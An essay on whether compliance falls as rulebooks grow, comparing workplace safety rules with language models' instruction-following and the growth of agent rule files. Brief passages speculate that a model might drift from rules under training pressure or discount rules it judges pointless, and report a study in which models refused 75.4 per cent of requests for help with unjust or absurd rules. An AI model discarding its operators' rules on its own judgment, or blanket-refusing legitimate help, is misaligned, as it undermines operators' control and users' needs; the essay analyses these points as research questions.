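# Does compliance fall as rulebooks grow? Evidence from workplaces and language models

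## Rules, violations and how compliance is measured

Employers write safety rules so that people can do dangerous work without getting hurt. Companies that deploy language models, the programs behind chatbots, write rules for how the models should behave towards users. Safety researchers have argued for decades that workers break rules more often as the rules multiply and conflict, and experimenters have reported since 2024 that models follow instructions less reliably as the list gets longer. The claim that compliance falls as rulebooks grow still needs testing, which requires first deciding what counts as a rule, what counts as breaking one, and how to quantify violations.

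Genesee & Wyoming's *Engineering Safety Rules & Procedures* (2018) is the rulebook for people who maintain track on the company's North American railways. It is about sixty pages long, and each worker signs a receipt accepting a duty to know it thoroughly and obey it. Its rules limit boot heels to an inch and a half, explain how to pull a spike and specify which side of a corridor to walk on. Workers must also follow the relevant parts of nineteen other listed sources, including the timetable, the environmental policy, the law and any further document that management may require. The receipt states that "deviations from the rules are not permitted", but also that conditions may arise which no rule covers, and that workers should then use sound judgement.

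Suppose a hotel chain uses a language model to answer guests in its website chat. The chain's software gives the model a system prompt, which is text an operator places before a conversation to tell a model how to behave. A long one might fill several pages. The model might have to answer in the guest's language, stay under 120 words, check the booking system before quoting a price, never discuss other guests, pass the conversation to staff if anyone mentions an injury, and follow another forty lines of rules. If a guest asks in Portuguese what a late checkout costs, a good reply has to satisfy the language, length and price rules at once, but the injury rule doesn't apply.

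### What safety rules are for

A rule is a standing statement of what a person or a model must, must not or should do in given circumstances. An instruction to a model counts as a rule if it applies to the whole response or session, like "answer in French throughout", rather than setting a single task, like "translate this sentence". A rulebook is any set of rules that its writers intend to be followed together, such as a safety manual or a system prompt.

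Hale, Borys and Adams write in *Safety regulation* that rules exist to influence behaviour. Rules specify what people should do or achieve, and attach a motive, such as fear of punishment or the wish to do a good job. They also make people predictable to one another, as when every driver keeps to the same side of the road, and they allocate blame. Hale, Heijer and Koornneef (2003) note that accident investigators commonly begin by asking whether anyone broke a safety rule, and that a breach makes an immediate case for liability. They also describe complex and dangerous organisations whose safety manuals run to many volumes.

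In 1998 Andrew Hale and Paul Swuste sorted safety rules into three types according to how much discretion each leaves to the person following it. *Guided by principles or rules*, by Pilbeam, Denyer and Sutliff, still used these types in 2025. The invented hotel examples in the last column suggest that the types fit rules for models just as well.

| Type | What the rule states | From the Genesee & Wyoming rulebook | For the hotel's model |
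|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | The result, leaving the method open | Use care to prevent injury to yourself and others | Protect guests' privacy |
| Process | How to arrive at the right behaviour | Hold a briefing before each task, identify the hazards, and change the method if the risk rises | Before answering a health question, work out whether the guest needs urgent help |
| Action | The exact behaviour | Never push a wrench; pull it | Never state a room number |

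Real rules mix these types. The railway's briefing rule, for example, is a process rule that contains an action rule requiring everyone present to document the briefing on an approved paper form.

Some types of rule are easier to check than others. An inspector can see whether a worker is wearing a hard hat without waiting for an accident. Hale and colleagues observe that someone must still decide who approves the hat, whether visitors need one and whether the site office is part of the site. Checking a rule like "drive safely" is mostly interpretation. Studies of compliance in both people and models therefore tend to use action rules, which researchers can check by counting words or looking at a machine guard. Relying on action rules also makes a rulebook longer, because it takes more of them to cover the same work.

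### Errors and violations

People depart from rules in two ways. One is error, which is unintended. The training sheet *Understanding human failure* divides errors into slips of action, lapses of memory, and mistakes. In a mistake, the person does what they meant to do but misunderstands the situation. *Reducing error and influencing behaviour* (1999), guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes an operator who ignored a tank's high-level alarms because he thought the tank could not have filled so fast. He did not know that the inlet pipe was now wider, and the tank overflowed.

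A violation is a person's deliberate departure from a rule. Few people who commit one mean any harm, but the term also covers those who do. The psychologist James Reason began studying violations after the Chernobyl nuclear disaster of 1986, in which he saw both a slip and violations on the same night. In *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour* (2008), he describes how an operator made the slip by letting the reactor's power drop below the planned level. The operators then deliberately shut down one safety system after another so that they could finish testing an electrical device that was itself a safety measure.

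Reason sorts violations by what drives them. In a routine violation, the shortcut has become the normal way to work. He compares this to the muddy track that walkers wear across a park because the architect's path is longer. HSE cites the inquiry into the Clapham rail crash in London, which found that maintenance staff had routinely abandoned the prescribed method for certain tasks. Optimising violations serve a personal aim such as excitement or relief from boredom. For example, a ship's officer who wants to show off his handling steers closer to another vessel than the procedures allow. Reason hesitates to call these a separate type, and HSE's guidance doesn't include this category.

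Situational violations happen when a job can't be done without breaking a rule. Reason's example is the British Rail shunter, who coupled wagons together. The rulebook prohibited shunters from standing between wagons while an engine pushed one set towards another. But sometimes the coupling shackle was too short to reach unless the buffers were compressed, which happened only at the moment the wagons met. To couple those wagons, a shunter had to stand between them and break the rule. Several shunters died between the buffers each year. Exceptional violations happen in rare or unfamiliar emergencies. Reason describes two people inspecting a pipeline, one of whom collapses from poisonous gas in the inspection pit. The other was trained to stay out and radio for help but jumps in anyway.

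The difference matters for any claim about the number of rules. A driver who enjoys speed will probably speed however many rules there are. The shunter broke a rule because of what that rule prohibited, and a rulebook with more prohibitions has more chances of producing such a case. Reason adds that a violation that starts as the only way to get the job done may turn out to be the easier way, and then it becomes a habit. A violation that an observer records as routine may therefore have started as a situational one.

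Compliance is not the same as safety. After the first explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, the emergency procedures sent people to the accommodation area near the top of the platform, in the path of a later fireball. Most of those who complied died, while a group of divers who disobeyed and climbed down survived. A compliance rate measures how often people followed the rules, so whether they were right to follow them has to be judged separately.

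The line between error and violation is much harder to draw for language models. A researcher can score a reply as departing from a rule, but cannot tell from the score whether the rule had little influence because it sat in the middle of a long text or whether the model prioritized another instruction. It is therefore best to reserve "violation" for people and use "non-compliance" for models until experiments establish more about the cause.

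### How a language model receives rules

A language model takes in text and continues it. The simplest way to give it a rule is to include the rule in that text, as a system prompt does. The operator's software normally sends the system prompt and the conversation so far for each reply, so the model receives every rule each time, including those irrelevant to the guest's question.

Programmers do something similar with rule files. A coding agent is a model that can read, change and run the files in a software project. Before it starts work, it reads a text file, typically called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, where the project's team has written its conventions. The model receives this text much as it receives a system prompt. One difference is that the people who write the file are usually the ones affected by the results, and they can add a line whenever the agent does something they dislike.

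Developers can also use training to get a model to comply with rules. Some publish a model specification, which describes how their models should behave, and use it in training and evaluation. Examples are OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. A developer can write sample replies that conform to the specification, or have people or other models grade replies against it, and then adjust the model's internal numbers to make conforming replies more likely. The model can then act in line with a rule even when the rule is not in the text it is processing.

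How a rule reaches the model affects what researchers can count. An operator can number the lines of a system prompt, delete one and look at the next reply. A specification lists the rules the developer tried to teach, but nobody can tell by inspecting the finished model which ones it learned, and removing one requires further training. A model can be subject to both kinds of rule, as the hotel's model is to its developer's specification and the hotel's system prompt.

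### Per-rule and joint compliance

Suppose the hotel checks ten replies against five rules, all of which apply to every reply. The replies pass 46 of the fifty checks. Per-rule compliance, the share of applicable rules that the model or worker follows, averaged over rules, is 92 per cent. The four failures are in four different replies, so only six replies follow all five rules. Joint compliance, the share of cases that satisfy every applicable rule, is 60 per cent.

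| Ten replies | Checks passed | Per-rule compliance | Fully compliant replies | Joint compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five rules, failures in four replies | 46 of 50 | 92% | 6 | 60% |
| Five rules, all failures in one reply | 46 of 50 | 92% | 9 | 90% |
| Ten rules, failures in five replies | 95 of 100 | 95% | 5 | 50% |

Between the top and bottom rows, the hotel's rules double in number, per-rule compliance rises and joint compliance falls. From the same replies, one researcher could correctly report an improvement and another a decline. A third who counted breaches would find that they had risen from four to five, and might also call that a decline. Joint compliance tends to fall as rules accumulate even if the model follows each rule as well as before, so a fall is weak evidence that new rules have made the model worse at following the old ones.

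The better measure depends on how much harm a single failure can do. If one missed item on a surgical checklist can kill the patient, joint compliance matters most. Per-rule compliance is probably enough for a list of style preferences. In many workplaces nobody expects perfect joint compliance, and British railway workers used to exploit this in disputes by following every rule. Reason recalls that crews who insisted on every break they were due left trains scattered around the country by the end of the day.

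Workplace studies seldom measure either quantity directly. Some ask people whether they use procedures, but a fitter who knows a procedure by heart can follow it without consulting it. In one petrochemical plant, 10 per cent said they used procedures during maintenance, according to figures Reason received in a personal communication. Signatures are also unreliable evidence of compliance. Dekker (2003), in *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*, describes aircraft mechanics who may have half an hour to get a plane with many faults ready for its next flight, sometimes without the right tools or parts. Their supervisors take a signature to mean that the mechanic followed the procedures, while the mechanics take it to mean that they got the job done despite these obstacles. Observers can also misread what they see, and HSE warns that mistakes caused by poor training often pass for violations.

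Measuring the size of a rulebook takes as much care as counting violations. Genesee & Wyoming lists eight lettered prohibitions under a single rule number, from sleeping on duty to carrying firearms, and a researcher could count them as one rule or eight. Counts from before and after a revision may also cover different things. The US Federal Railroad Administration's *The Impact of Safety Rules Revisions on Safety Culture, Incident Rates* (2003) reports that the railway CSX had 900 items before a revision and 222 after it, but the larger figure includes policies, job aids and training information, while the smaller one is described as safety rules alone.

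A rulebook's size is different from the number of applicable rules, meaning those that apply to a particular act or response. The track workers' book contains ten precautions for snowmobiles and nine for forklift trucks, none of which a worker needs when tightening a bolt. Another railway, Kansas City Southern, had 678 rules after its revision, but 98 of them were for clerical staff, who had previously had no rulebook, so those 98 gave track workers nothing more to obey. Unneeded rules may still do harm if they make the needed ones harder to find, and Hale and colleagues report that very large sets of rules leave firms unsure which ones apply to them. An experimenter who asks a model for one reply that obeys twenty instructions creates a different problem from finding the right rules, because all twenty apply at once. It would take further argument to show that a decline in compliance found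 in such an experiment also applies to the railway.

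## Why adding rules could lower compliance

Results from models carry over to railways only if compliance falls for the same reasons in both. Extra rules could lower compliance in at least five ways: they add chances to fail, they conflict with other rules, they exceed what a person or a model can keep track of, they take time and effort, and pointless ones weaken respect for the rest. Some of these would affect anything that follows rules, while others would affect only someone who gets tired, has other things to do or loses respect for the rulebook.

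### Accumulation

Suppose the hotel's model follows each rule with probability p, and breaking one rule doesn't change its chance of breaking another. If n rules apply to a reply, the reply follows all of them with probability pⁿ.

| Applicable rules | Joint compliance if p = 0.99 | Joint compliance if p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 99.0% |
| 50 | 60.5% | 95.1% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 90.5% |

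At p = 0.99, joint compliance falls from about 90 per cent with 10 applicable rules to about 37 per cent with 100, although the model follows each rule exactly as often as before. With 100 rules, replies contain one failure on average. To get joint compliance back to 90 per cent, the hotel would need a p of about 0.999 (the hundredth root of 0.9), which means the model would have to fail on each rule about a tenth as often.

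Accumulation needs no motive, so it applies to surgeons as much as to chatbots. *Adhering to a national surgical care bundle* reports how often hospitals followed four rules for preventing wound infections, which covered antibiotics, hair removal, body temperature and hygiene. By 2014 they followed each rule in 82 to 96 per cent of operations, but all four in only 64 per cent. (The joint figure comes from the smaller set of operations with records for all four rules.)

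The formula assumes that failures are independent, but they may cluster, as the hotel's ten replies showed. If a model follows each of 100 rules 99 per cent of the time, joint compliance can be anything from zero, if every reply contains exactly one failure, to 99 per cent, if all the failures fall in the same 1 per cent of replies. The phi coefficient measures how far two kinds of failure coincide. It is 0 when they are independent and positive when they tend to occur together.

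Failures in medical care seem to cluster slightly. *Combining QOF data with the care bundle approach* (De Wet, McKay and Bowie, 2012) examined records from nine general practices in the west of Scotland, which earned payments for meeting targets. For stroke patients, the practices met targets on blood pressure, cholesterol, blood-thinning drugs and flu vaccination at rates of 91.5, 86.7, 96.6 and 93.7 per cent. If failures were independent, 71.8 per cent of patients would have met all four targets, but 74.1 per cent did. For the six heart disease targets, the expected figure is 60.3 per cent and the observed figure 64 per cent. One likely reason is that a patient who seldom visits the practice misses several things at once.

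Language models' failures are also nearly independent, according to *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026). Vasileva gave 15 models up to twelve writing rules at a time and found an average phi of 0.067. Higher values mostly came from rules that depended on the same feature of the reply. If a model wrote the wrong number of sentences, for example, it failed every rule that involved the sentence count.

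Vasileva concludes that the rate of following all the rules is roughly the product of the per-rule rates, but this doesn't hold for the pooled averages. With eight rules, the models followed each one about 41 per cent of the time. Raising 0.41 to the eighth power predicts that less than 0.1 per cent of replies would follow all eight, but 5.7 per cent did. Most of those replies presumably came from the stronger models and the easier sets of rules.

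The same thing would happen in a workforce. Suppose half of a crew always follow each of ten rules and the other half follow each rule 80 per cent of the time. Average compliance with each rule is 90 per cent. If failures were independent, the crew would follow all ten rules 35 per cent of the time, but they actually do so 55 per cent of the time. A researcher who has only the average for each rule can't tell whether failures are independent.

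Early success can also make later success more likely. In *Sanzaru* (2026), teams of AI agents had to cut wires with the help of a manual. They succeeded 79 per cent of the time when the task required one cut. If each cut's success had been independent of the others, they would have succeeded 31 per cent of the time when it required five. They succeeded 52 per cent of the time, because a team that had worked out how to make the first cut could reuse its method. The cuts were similar, though, and a rulebook of unrelated rules offers fewer chances to reuse a method.

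### Conflict

A new rule can conflict with any rule already in the book. Among n rules there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, so growing from 10 rules to 100 raises the number of pairs 110-fold, from 45 to 4,950. If one pair in a thousand conflicts, a book of 10 rules probably contains no conflicts and a book of 100 contains about five.

The way Vasileva built test sets provides a check on this arithmetic. A program drew rules at random from 36 types and rejected any set that no reply could satisfy, such as one that banned the letter "e" and required the word "telephone". It rejected about 32 per cent of sets of four rules and 98 per cent of sets of twelve. Four rules make six pairs, so a 32 per cent rejection rate suggests that about 6 per cent of pairs clash. Twelve rules make 66 pairs. If pairs clash at the same rate, between 98 and 99 per cent of sets of twelve would contain a clash, close to the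 98 per cent that the program rejected.

Workplace rules surely clash less often than these artificial ones, and the rate of clashes may change as a rulebook grows. A single author can check each new rule against the old ones, but separate departments are less likely to do so. Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse write in *Learning from "Shadow Security"* (2014) that organisations have no systematic way to ensure their security policies don't contradict each other. Doctors in the United States get preventive care guidelines from several bodies, and *Estimated time spent on preventive services by primary care physicians* (2008) describes these guidelines as competing and often inconsistent. But the railway's snowmobile and forklift rules will hardly ever apply to the same job, so pairs like that add little risk of conflict.

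Counting pairs also misses conflicts that appear only when three rules are combined. Suppose the hotel tells its model to reply in at most 50 words, list exactly five options and use at least 12 words for each. Any two of these rules are compatible, but all three together require at least 60 words in a reply of no more than 50. There are 120 trios among 10 rules and 161,700 among 100.

Conflict between rules lowers compliance with those rules but not with the others. When two rules conflict in a particular case, a person or model can follow at most one, so joint compliance for that case is zero. The British Rail shunter who couldn't reach the coupling had to break a rule or leave the wagons uncoupled, however much he respected the rulebook. Similarly, a model told to reply entirely in a rigid data format and also to add ordinary headings can't do both.

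Some pairs of rules are logically compatible, but a model still fails to follow them together. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) detects these pairs by taking the rate at which a model follows both rules and subtracting the product of the rates for each rule. If a model follows one rule 90 per cent of the time and the other 80 per cent, independence would mean it follows both 72 per cent of the time. An observed rate of 10 per cent would point to a conflict. The measure can't show why a pair fails, however, and two difficult rules might be too much for the model at once.

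### Limits of knowledge and attention

A worker can't deliberately follow a rule they have never read or have forgotten. Kirlappos and Sasse think employees can't memorise every behaviour their organisation's security policy approves. Ignorance doesn't always lead to a breach, since people may do the sensible thing anyway. One employee who admitted to knowing no policies still told Kirlappos and colleagues about not leaving confidential information on desks.

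Here p falls as the rulebook grows, whereas under accumulation it stays the same. If compliance with each rule slips from 99 to 95 per cent as a rulebook grows to 100 applicable rules, joint compliance is 0.6 per cent instead of 36.6 per cent. Rules that don't apply can lower p further by making the applicable ones harder to find. All of this can happen without anyone having a motive to break the rules. Showing people only the rules for their current task should help.

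A model can read the full text of every rule in its system prompt, so its problem is different from human forgetting. *Can Language Models Follow Multiple Turns of Entangled Instructions?* (2025) reports that models can reproduce earlier instructions well but fail to combine several related ones. It attributes this to the models' attention mechanisms, the components that determine how much each part of a text influences the next word. Human forgetting is a better comparison for rules that a developer has tried to teach through training.

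Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, ran a test that helps separate limited attention from accumulation. They gave models up to ten compatible writing instructions and predicted joint compliance in two ways. Multiplying the rates at which a model followed each instruction on its own gave predictions that were off by an average of 34 percentage points at ten instructions. Multiplying the rates at which it followed each instruction with the other nine present reduced the error to 2 points. Accumulation alone therefore can't explain the result, because the presence of other instructions changed how often the models followed each one. Once the rates reflected that change, treating failures as independent worked well.

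It is harder to say whether attention was the cause. In a separate programming test, two models from 2024 obeyed a limit on line length 99 and 97 per cent of the time when it was the only style rule, but 20 and 2 per cent of the time when five other rules were present. One of the five required a standard licence notice, and a model that copied the notice in long lines would have broken the limit. Harada and colleagues chose rules that a program could satisfy together, but these two may still have conflicted in practice.

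In Vasileva's tests, adding rules reduced compliance most for rules that a model has to track throughout a reply, such as using an exact number of words, and much less for rules it can satisfy once, such as including a particular word. Better models can cope with longer lists, as we would expect if limited attention is the cause. *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, from the software company Arize, reports that leading models lost track at about 2,000 instructions in 2026, up from 200 to 300 a year earlier.

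### Cost

Following a rule usually takes time or effort that a person could spend on something else. For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't comply with computer security policies. The answers suggested that employees weigh the drawbacks they experience or expect against the benefits. People comply up to a certain point, after which compliance declines. Beautement and colleagues therefore advise managers to treat employees' willingness to comply like a financial budget and use it where compliance matters most.

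The burdens of compliance include mental effort, delays and having to start a task again. Sasse, in *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, adds that these burdens build up across tasks and that the perceived burden matters more than the measurable one. The examples include spending 30 minutes a day logging in and two hours a month updating passwords. Some users respond by using devices that jiggle the mouse to keep the screen from locking.

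In a simple version of the budget, an employee will spend 30 minutes a day on rules that take two minutes each, which is enough time for 15 rules. With 30 rules, the employee follows only half of them, and joint compliance falls to zero as soon as a sixteenth rule is added. Real people's tolerance varies, which would make the drop less sudden, but the pattern still differs from accumulation. Compliance with a given rule holds up until the budget runs out, and then employees are likely to drop the rules that seem to take the most effort for the least benefit. Making one demanding rule easier to follow should also improve compliance with the others.

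Sometimes people don't have time to follow every rule, however willing they are. *Family Physicians as Team Leaders* (2009) estimates that a family doctor would need 21.7 hours a day to provide acute care and follow all the guidelines on prevention and the ten most common chronic diseases. Doctors actually spent about eight hours a day with patients, so they would have to leave out some of this care.

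In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), Jens Rasmussen, who studied industrial risk at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, explained how these pressures change work over time. He described three boundaries. Beyond the first, the firm fails financially; beyond the second, the workload becomes unacceptable; and beyond the third, the work is no longer safe. Workers vary their methods from day to day and discover which take less effort, while managers press for lower costs. Both pressures push work away from the first two boundaries and towards the third.

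Rasmussen applies this to the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. The people responsible for cargo, passengers, schedules and docking had each tried to save money or time in their own part of the operation, and none of them could easily see the combined effect. Overlapping safeguards make such drift harder to notice, because breaching one has no visible result while the others still work. A company could therefore add a safety rule as an extra precaution and not realise that staff had stopped following it.

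Drift can lower compliance for years even if no one adds a rule. More rules could speed it up, because each one increases the effort that a shortcut saves. Rasmussen also points out that people write instructions for one task at a time, while workers often have several tasks going at once. A worker who has time to follow either of two rules may then not have time to follow both. Safety campaigns can counter drift, but in his view only while managers keep up the pressure.

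A language model has a limited amount of processing for each reply. It doesn't tire from one reply to the next, and this explanation doesn't require it to resent the work. Harada and colleagues found that models that reason at length before answering followed more instructions, and that one of them, o3-mini, did best at its highest effort setting. An operator who chooses a lower setting to save money could reduce compliance, but the motive would be the operator's, not the model's.

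More processing doesn't reliably improve compliance, however. When Vasileva told three models to plan before writing, they did no better at following many rules. Asking them to check and revise their replies improved DeepSeek V4 Pro's results by 11.5 percentage points but didn't help Claude 4.7 Opus. A model could develop something closer to Rasmussen's drift during training if its developer rewards it more for finishing tasks than for following rules along the way.

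### Loss of credibility

Lack of time explains why people ignore demanding rules better than it explains why they ignore easy ones. Drawing on earlier research, Kirlappos and colleagues describe how burdensome security measures frustrate employees until they discount everything the security department says. This discourages them from complying even with measures that cause little trouble, because "it all adds up".

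Suppose a building site requires a signed form for borrowing a stepladder. A worker who finds this ridiculous may pay less attention to the sign about live cables. The sign hasn't changed and obeying it takes no effort, but the worker now thinks less of the people who put it there. This effect depends on the quality of the added rules, not their number. A single absurd rule might damage credibility, even though adding ten rules that workers consider sensible should not. Withdrawing the form should then improve compliance with the sign, even if hardly anyone borrowed the stepladder.

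Joint compliance would fall too, but probably by less than we would predict by multiplying the rules' average compliance rates. Failures would be concentrated among particular workers, because those who had lost respect for the rulebook would break many rules and those who still trusted it would break few.

Adding rules could lower compliance by causing resentment, though this explanation assumes that a person is following them. It could also make the rest of the rulebook less credible. Someone who finds several bad rules may reasonably conclude that whoever wrote them doesn't understand the work and that the other rules are probably bad too. A model could in principle draw the same conclusion without resenting anything.

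The closest evidence suggests that models don't readily act on such conclusions. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested 18 model configurations with requests for help getting round rules that were unjust, absurd, imposed without proper authority or open to a justified exception. One example was a housing policy that discriminates against families. The models refused 75.4 per cent of the requests, even though they engaged with what was wrong with the rule in 57.5 per cent of cases.

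The study by Pattison and colleagues is only indirect evidence about rulebooks. The rules came from landlords, employers and governments and applied to the user, so a model that refused was declining to help someone else break a rule. Each request also concerned a single situation, so they didn't test whether a bad rule lowers compliance with a good one. A direct test would give a model the same ten useful rules twice, once with twenty sensible additions and once with twenty silly ones of similar length and difficulty.

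### Telling the mechanisms apart

Several mechanisms can operate at once, and a fall in joint compliance is consistent with all five. A study can distinguish them better by tracking compliance with one rule while the other rules change. For example, adding rules that never apply should not affect compliance with that rule if accumulation is the cause, but could lower it if attention is the problem. Comparing workplaces is more likely to mislead, because a company may have written more rules in response to violations.

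| Mechanism | Compliance with one given rule as others are added | Joint compliance | Needs a motive? | Could it operate in a model? | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulation | Stays the same | Falls as pⁿ if failures are independent, and more slowly if they cluster | No | Yes | Multiplying the rates for rules tested alone predicts joint compliance, if failures are independent |
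| Conflict | Falls only if a new rule clashes with it | Zero in every case where rules clash | No | Yes | Removing one of two clashing rules restores compliance with the other |
| Limits of knowledge and attention | Falls even if the new rules are sensible and compatible | Falls faster than accumulation predicts | No | Yes | Showing only the applicable rules raises compliance |
| Cost | Holds until time or willingness runs out, then falls, with costly rules going first | Drops sharply once the budget runs out | Yes, unless full compliance is physically impossible | Only in a changed form, through limits on processing or pressures in training | Making one rule cheaper raises compliance with others |
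| Loss of credibility | Falls if the new rules seem pointless, even when the given rule is easy | Falls, with failures clustered in people who have lost respect for the rules | Yes, in the form of resentment; inference alone might also do it | Possible through inference, but unproven | Withdrawing pointless rules raises compliance with the rest, even if they took no time |

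## Records of how rulebooks grow

In most of the historical records that researchers have examined, rules accumulate, but the growth often slows and sometimes reverses.

### Universities, laws and regulators

*The Dynamics of Rules* (2000), by James March, Martin Schulz and Xueguang Zhou, traces Stanford University's written rules from its founding in 1891 until 1987. According to a Finnish review of the book, Vakkuri's *Organisaation sääntöjärjestelmän kehittyminen, esimerkkinä Stanfordin yliopisto* (2002), Stanford created more rules than it dropped, but the number of rules didn't grow exponentially. New administrative rules tended to follow problems such as falling public funding, rising student numbers and new outside regulation. The number of rules wasn't directly linked to the university's growth.

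Schulz (1998), in *Limits to bureaucratic growth*, found in records from a large American research university that the more rules it had, the more slowly it produced new ones. This is the opposite of what we would expect if rules bred more rules. He argues that each rule turns some kind of problem into routine. Once a university has a procedure for disputed grades, for example, the next disputed grade doesn't prompt anyone to write a rule. This is a reason to doubt that rulebooks grow without limit, but a rulebook can keep growing even as new rules become less frequent. If a university drops five rules a year, its rulebook still grows by five a year after the number of new rules falls from 20 a year to ten.

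The number of rules can also understate growth, because people lengthen existing rules when they revise them. Revisions were more common than either new rules or repeals in Dutch higher education between 1960 and 2004, according to *Changing national rules*. In *SAIL Navigation*, a humorous guide to Stanford's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, Earnest (1978) joked that the university's regulations were doubling in weight every three years or less. His binder of them weighed two kilograms.

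Laws can shrink as well as grow. *Weber and legal rule evolution* (Jennings, Schulz and colleagues, 2005) examined every section of a regional water law over 90 years. Both the number of sections and the amount of text fell overall, because periods of gradual expansion alternated with rapid collapses. Most of the expansion came from revisions to existing sections.

Other laws have only grown. Kaufmann and van Witteloostuijn (2012), in *European and national rules as potential red tape drivers*, found drastic increases in every type of rule they counted in Dutch competition law between 1962 and 2010. Their later study, *Do rules breed rules?* (2018), found that the rules affecting Gasunie, a Dutch gas transport company, had increased substantially at every level, from international bodies down to the company itself. Their interviews suggested that rule-makers at these levels shared responsibility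 for the excess. A company's rulebook can therefore grow even if its managers would prefer a short one.

Safety regulation has grown too. Dekker (2014), in *Employees*, cites a count by Townsend in which the number of safety statutes doubled between 1974 and 2008, while the regulations interpreting and applying them increased a hundredfold. Dekker also quotes the aviation researcher René Amalberti, who wrote in 2001 that the industry was gaining over 200 policies, rules and pieces of guidance a year. Amalberti called the system "purely additive" because nobody really knew which rules affected safety, so nobody removed the old ones. Dekker accepts that regulation made work much safer during the twentieth century, so these figures don't show that the added rules were useless. They also cover whole industries, and any one worker has to follow only a fraction of the rules.

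### Why safety rules are hard to remove

Some of what accumulates is safety clutter, which is procedures and activities done in the name of safety that don't make the work safer. David Provan, a former safety manager, coined the term with Drew Rae, Sidney Dekker and others. *Safety clutter*, by Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, describes the three processes that Provan's group thinks produce it: duplication, generalisation and over-specification.

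*Decluttering Safety* (Lim, Lingard and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of duplicated safety work on Australian building sites, where documents called method statements set out how to do a job safely. According to an employers' representative, some had reached 60 to 90 pages and nobody was reading them, so workers were also given a card on which to assess the hazards again.

Generalisation means applying a rule where the risk it addresses is absent. Dekker quotes an Australian wildlife surveyor who has to wear a hard hat even in treeless fields. In *Safety clutter and what to do about it* (2020), Provan describes companies that required permits for high-risk jobs and then for every job. Workers became very quick at filling in the forms and stopped giving the dangerous jobs extra thought.

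Over-specification adds unnecessary detail. Provan says on The Safety of Work, a podcast he presents with Rae, that he once found a 28-page instruction for spraying weeds on a concrete path with a biodegradable weedkiller that any supermarket sells.

These processes make rulebooks grow because companies remove fewer rules than they add. According to Raheemy and colleagues, this happens because adding a safety task is easier than removing one, and because accidents and outside pressure often prompt additions, while few occasions prompt anyone to look for tasks to remove. Some of the outside pressure comes from auditors. A contractor told Lim and colleagues that four or five auditors reviewed the firm's safety system each year and disagreed about what should be in it.

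In myosh's *How organisations accumulate safety clutter and how to reduce it*, Mohammed Ibrahim Shire of Griffith University's Safety Science Innovation Lab reports that the organisations the lab studied required no evidence for adding a safety activity but strong evidence for removing one. Such evidence is hard to get because serious accidents are rare, so a company could go years without a useful precaution before anything went wrong.

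Provan adds that anyone who questions a safety form risks seeming not to care about safety. Others worry they will go to jail if they remove a form and an accident follows. He describes a company whose drivers had to fill in a form with their route and planned breaks and get a manager to sign it. The company later began tracking every vehicle in real time, but drivers kept filling in the form. When Provan asked why, the staff first defended it, then agreed they probably didn't need it. A contractor told Lim and colleagues a very similar story.

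A useless rule can survive because everyone appears to follow it. At one mine, Provan helped review a month of cards on which workers were supposed to identify hazards before starting a job. Only two of the roughly 8,000 cards named a hazard. The same worker had written both, on consecutive days, about the same broken machine. On the third day the machine was still broken, but the worker did the job anyway and ticked the boxes as if everything were fine. Doing what a rule visibly demands without serving its purpose is called surface compliance. The mine's managers took the number of completed cards as proof that the system worked, so they had no reason to withdraw it.

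Most of this evidence consists of interviews and anecdotes, and Provan runs a consultancy that advises companies on safety. The evidence gives plausible reasons why safety manuals grow, but it doesn't show how fast they grow or how much of their content is clutter. Raheemy and colleagues observed work on 11 construction sites and held three focus groups with safety practitioners. They found that much clutter is "conditional", meaning that a useful activity becomes wasteful because of how a company designs or carries it out. A long rulebook may therefore contain a lot of waste but few rules that a company could just delete.

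### Rule files for coding agents

Software projects provide much better records. Programmers save their changes in batches called commits, which show when each line of a rule file was added or removed. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) used commit histories to follow 247,694 instructions in 1,867 public projects. The number of instructions in a file rose by an average of 226 per cent over its lifetime, and the median file ended with 39. Individual instructions also got longer.

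About half of the instructions had disappeared by the end of the records. Wholesale rewrites, which Chakrabarti defines as commits that remove at least three-quarters of a file's instructions, accounted for 67.2 per cent of the disappearances. Programmers deleted only about one instruction in six individually. The pattern resembles that of the water law, with gradual growth and then a sudden collapse.

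Chakrabarti examined 52 files around their first rewrite, which cut the median file by 73.1 per cent. The files grew by 2.8 per cent per commit before the rewrite and 4.8 per cent afterwards, but they were so much smaller by then that they gained fewer instructions per commit. For example, a file of 100 instructions growing by 2.8 per cent gains about three per commit, while a file cut to 27 and growing by 4.8 per cent gains one or two. Ten commits after the rewrite, the median file was still 60.7 per cent below its old size. At 4.8 per cent per commit, a file would take about 28 commits after the rewrite to grow back.

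### A model of forgotten reasons

Chakrabarti attributes this to programmers forgetting why they added an instruction and then not daring to delete it. Suppose the hotel's system prompt contains the rules "never state a room number" and "never discuss other guests", and nobody remembers why. If a stranger asks which room a guest is in, either rule is enough to make the model refuse. The hotel could delete either rule on its own, test the model and see no difference. But if it deleted both, the model might answer the stranger.

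Testing rules one at a time can therefore give the wrong answer. To be certain which deletions are safe, the hotel would have to test every combination of rules, and the number of combinations doubles with each added rule, from 1,024 for ten rules to about 550 billion for 39. This is a worst case, since most teams would just delete a rule and watch for problems. Still, a note explaining why someone added a rule would make it much easier to decide whether to delete it, and only 0.9 per cent of the instructions in Chakrabarti's data came with one.

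The model assumes that programmers delete a rule only if they can still recover the reason for it and the rule turns out to be unnecessary. If a is the rule's age in commits, the chance of deletion at that age is approximately

h(a) = ρ(a) × s(a)

where ρ(a) is the chance that the reason is still recoverable and s(a) is the chance that the rule is unnecessary. Chakrabarti assumes that forgetting happens at a constant rate, so that ρ(a) = e^(−ba), and estimates b at 0.222. The chance of recovering a reason then falls by about a fifth with each commit and halves every 3.1 commits.

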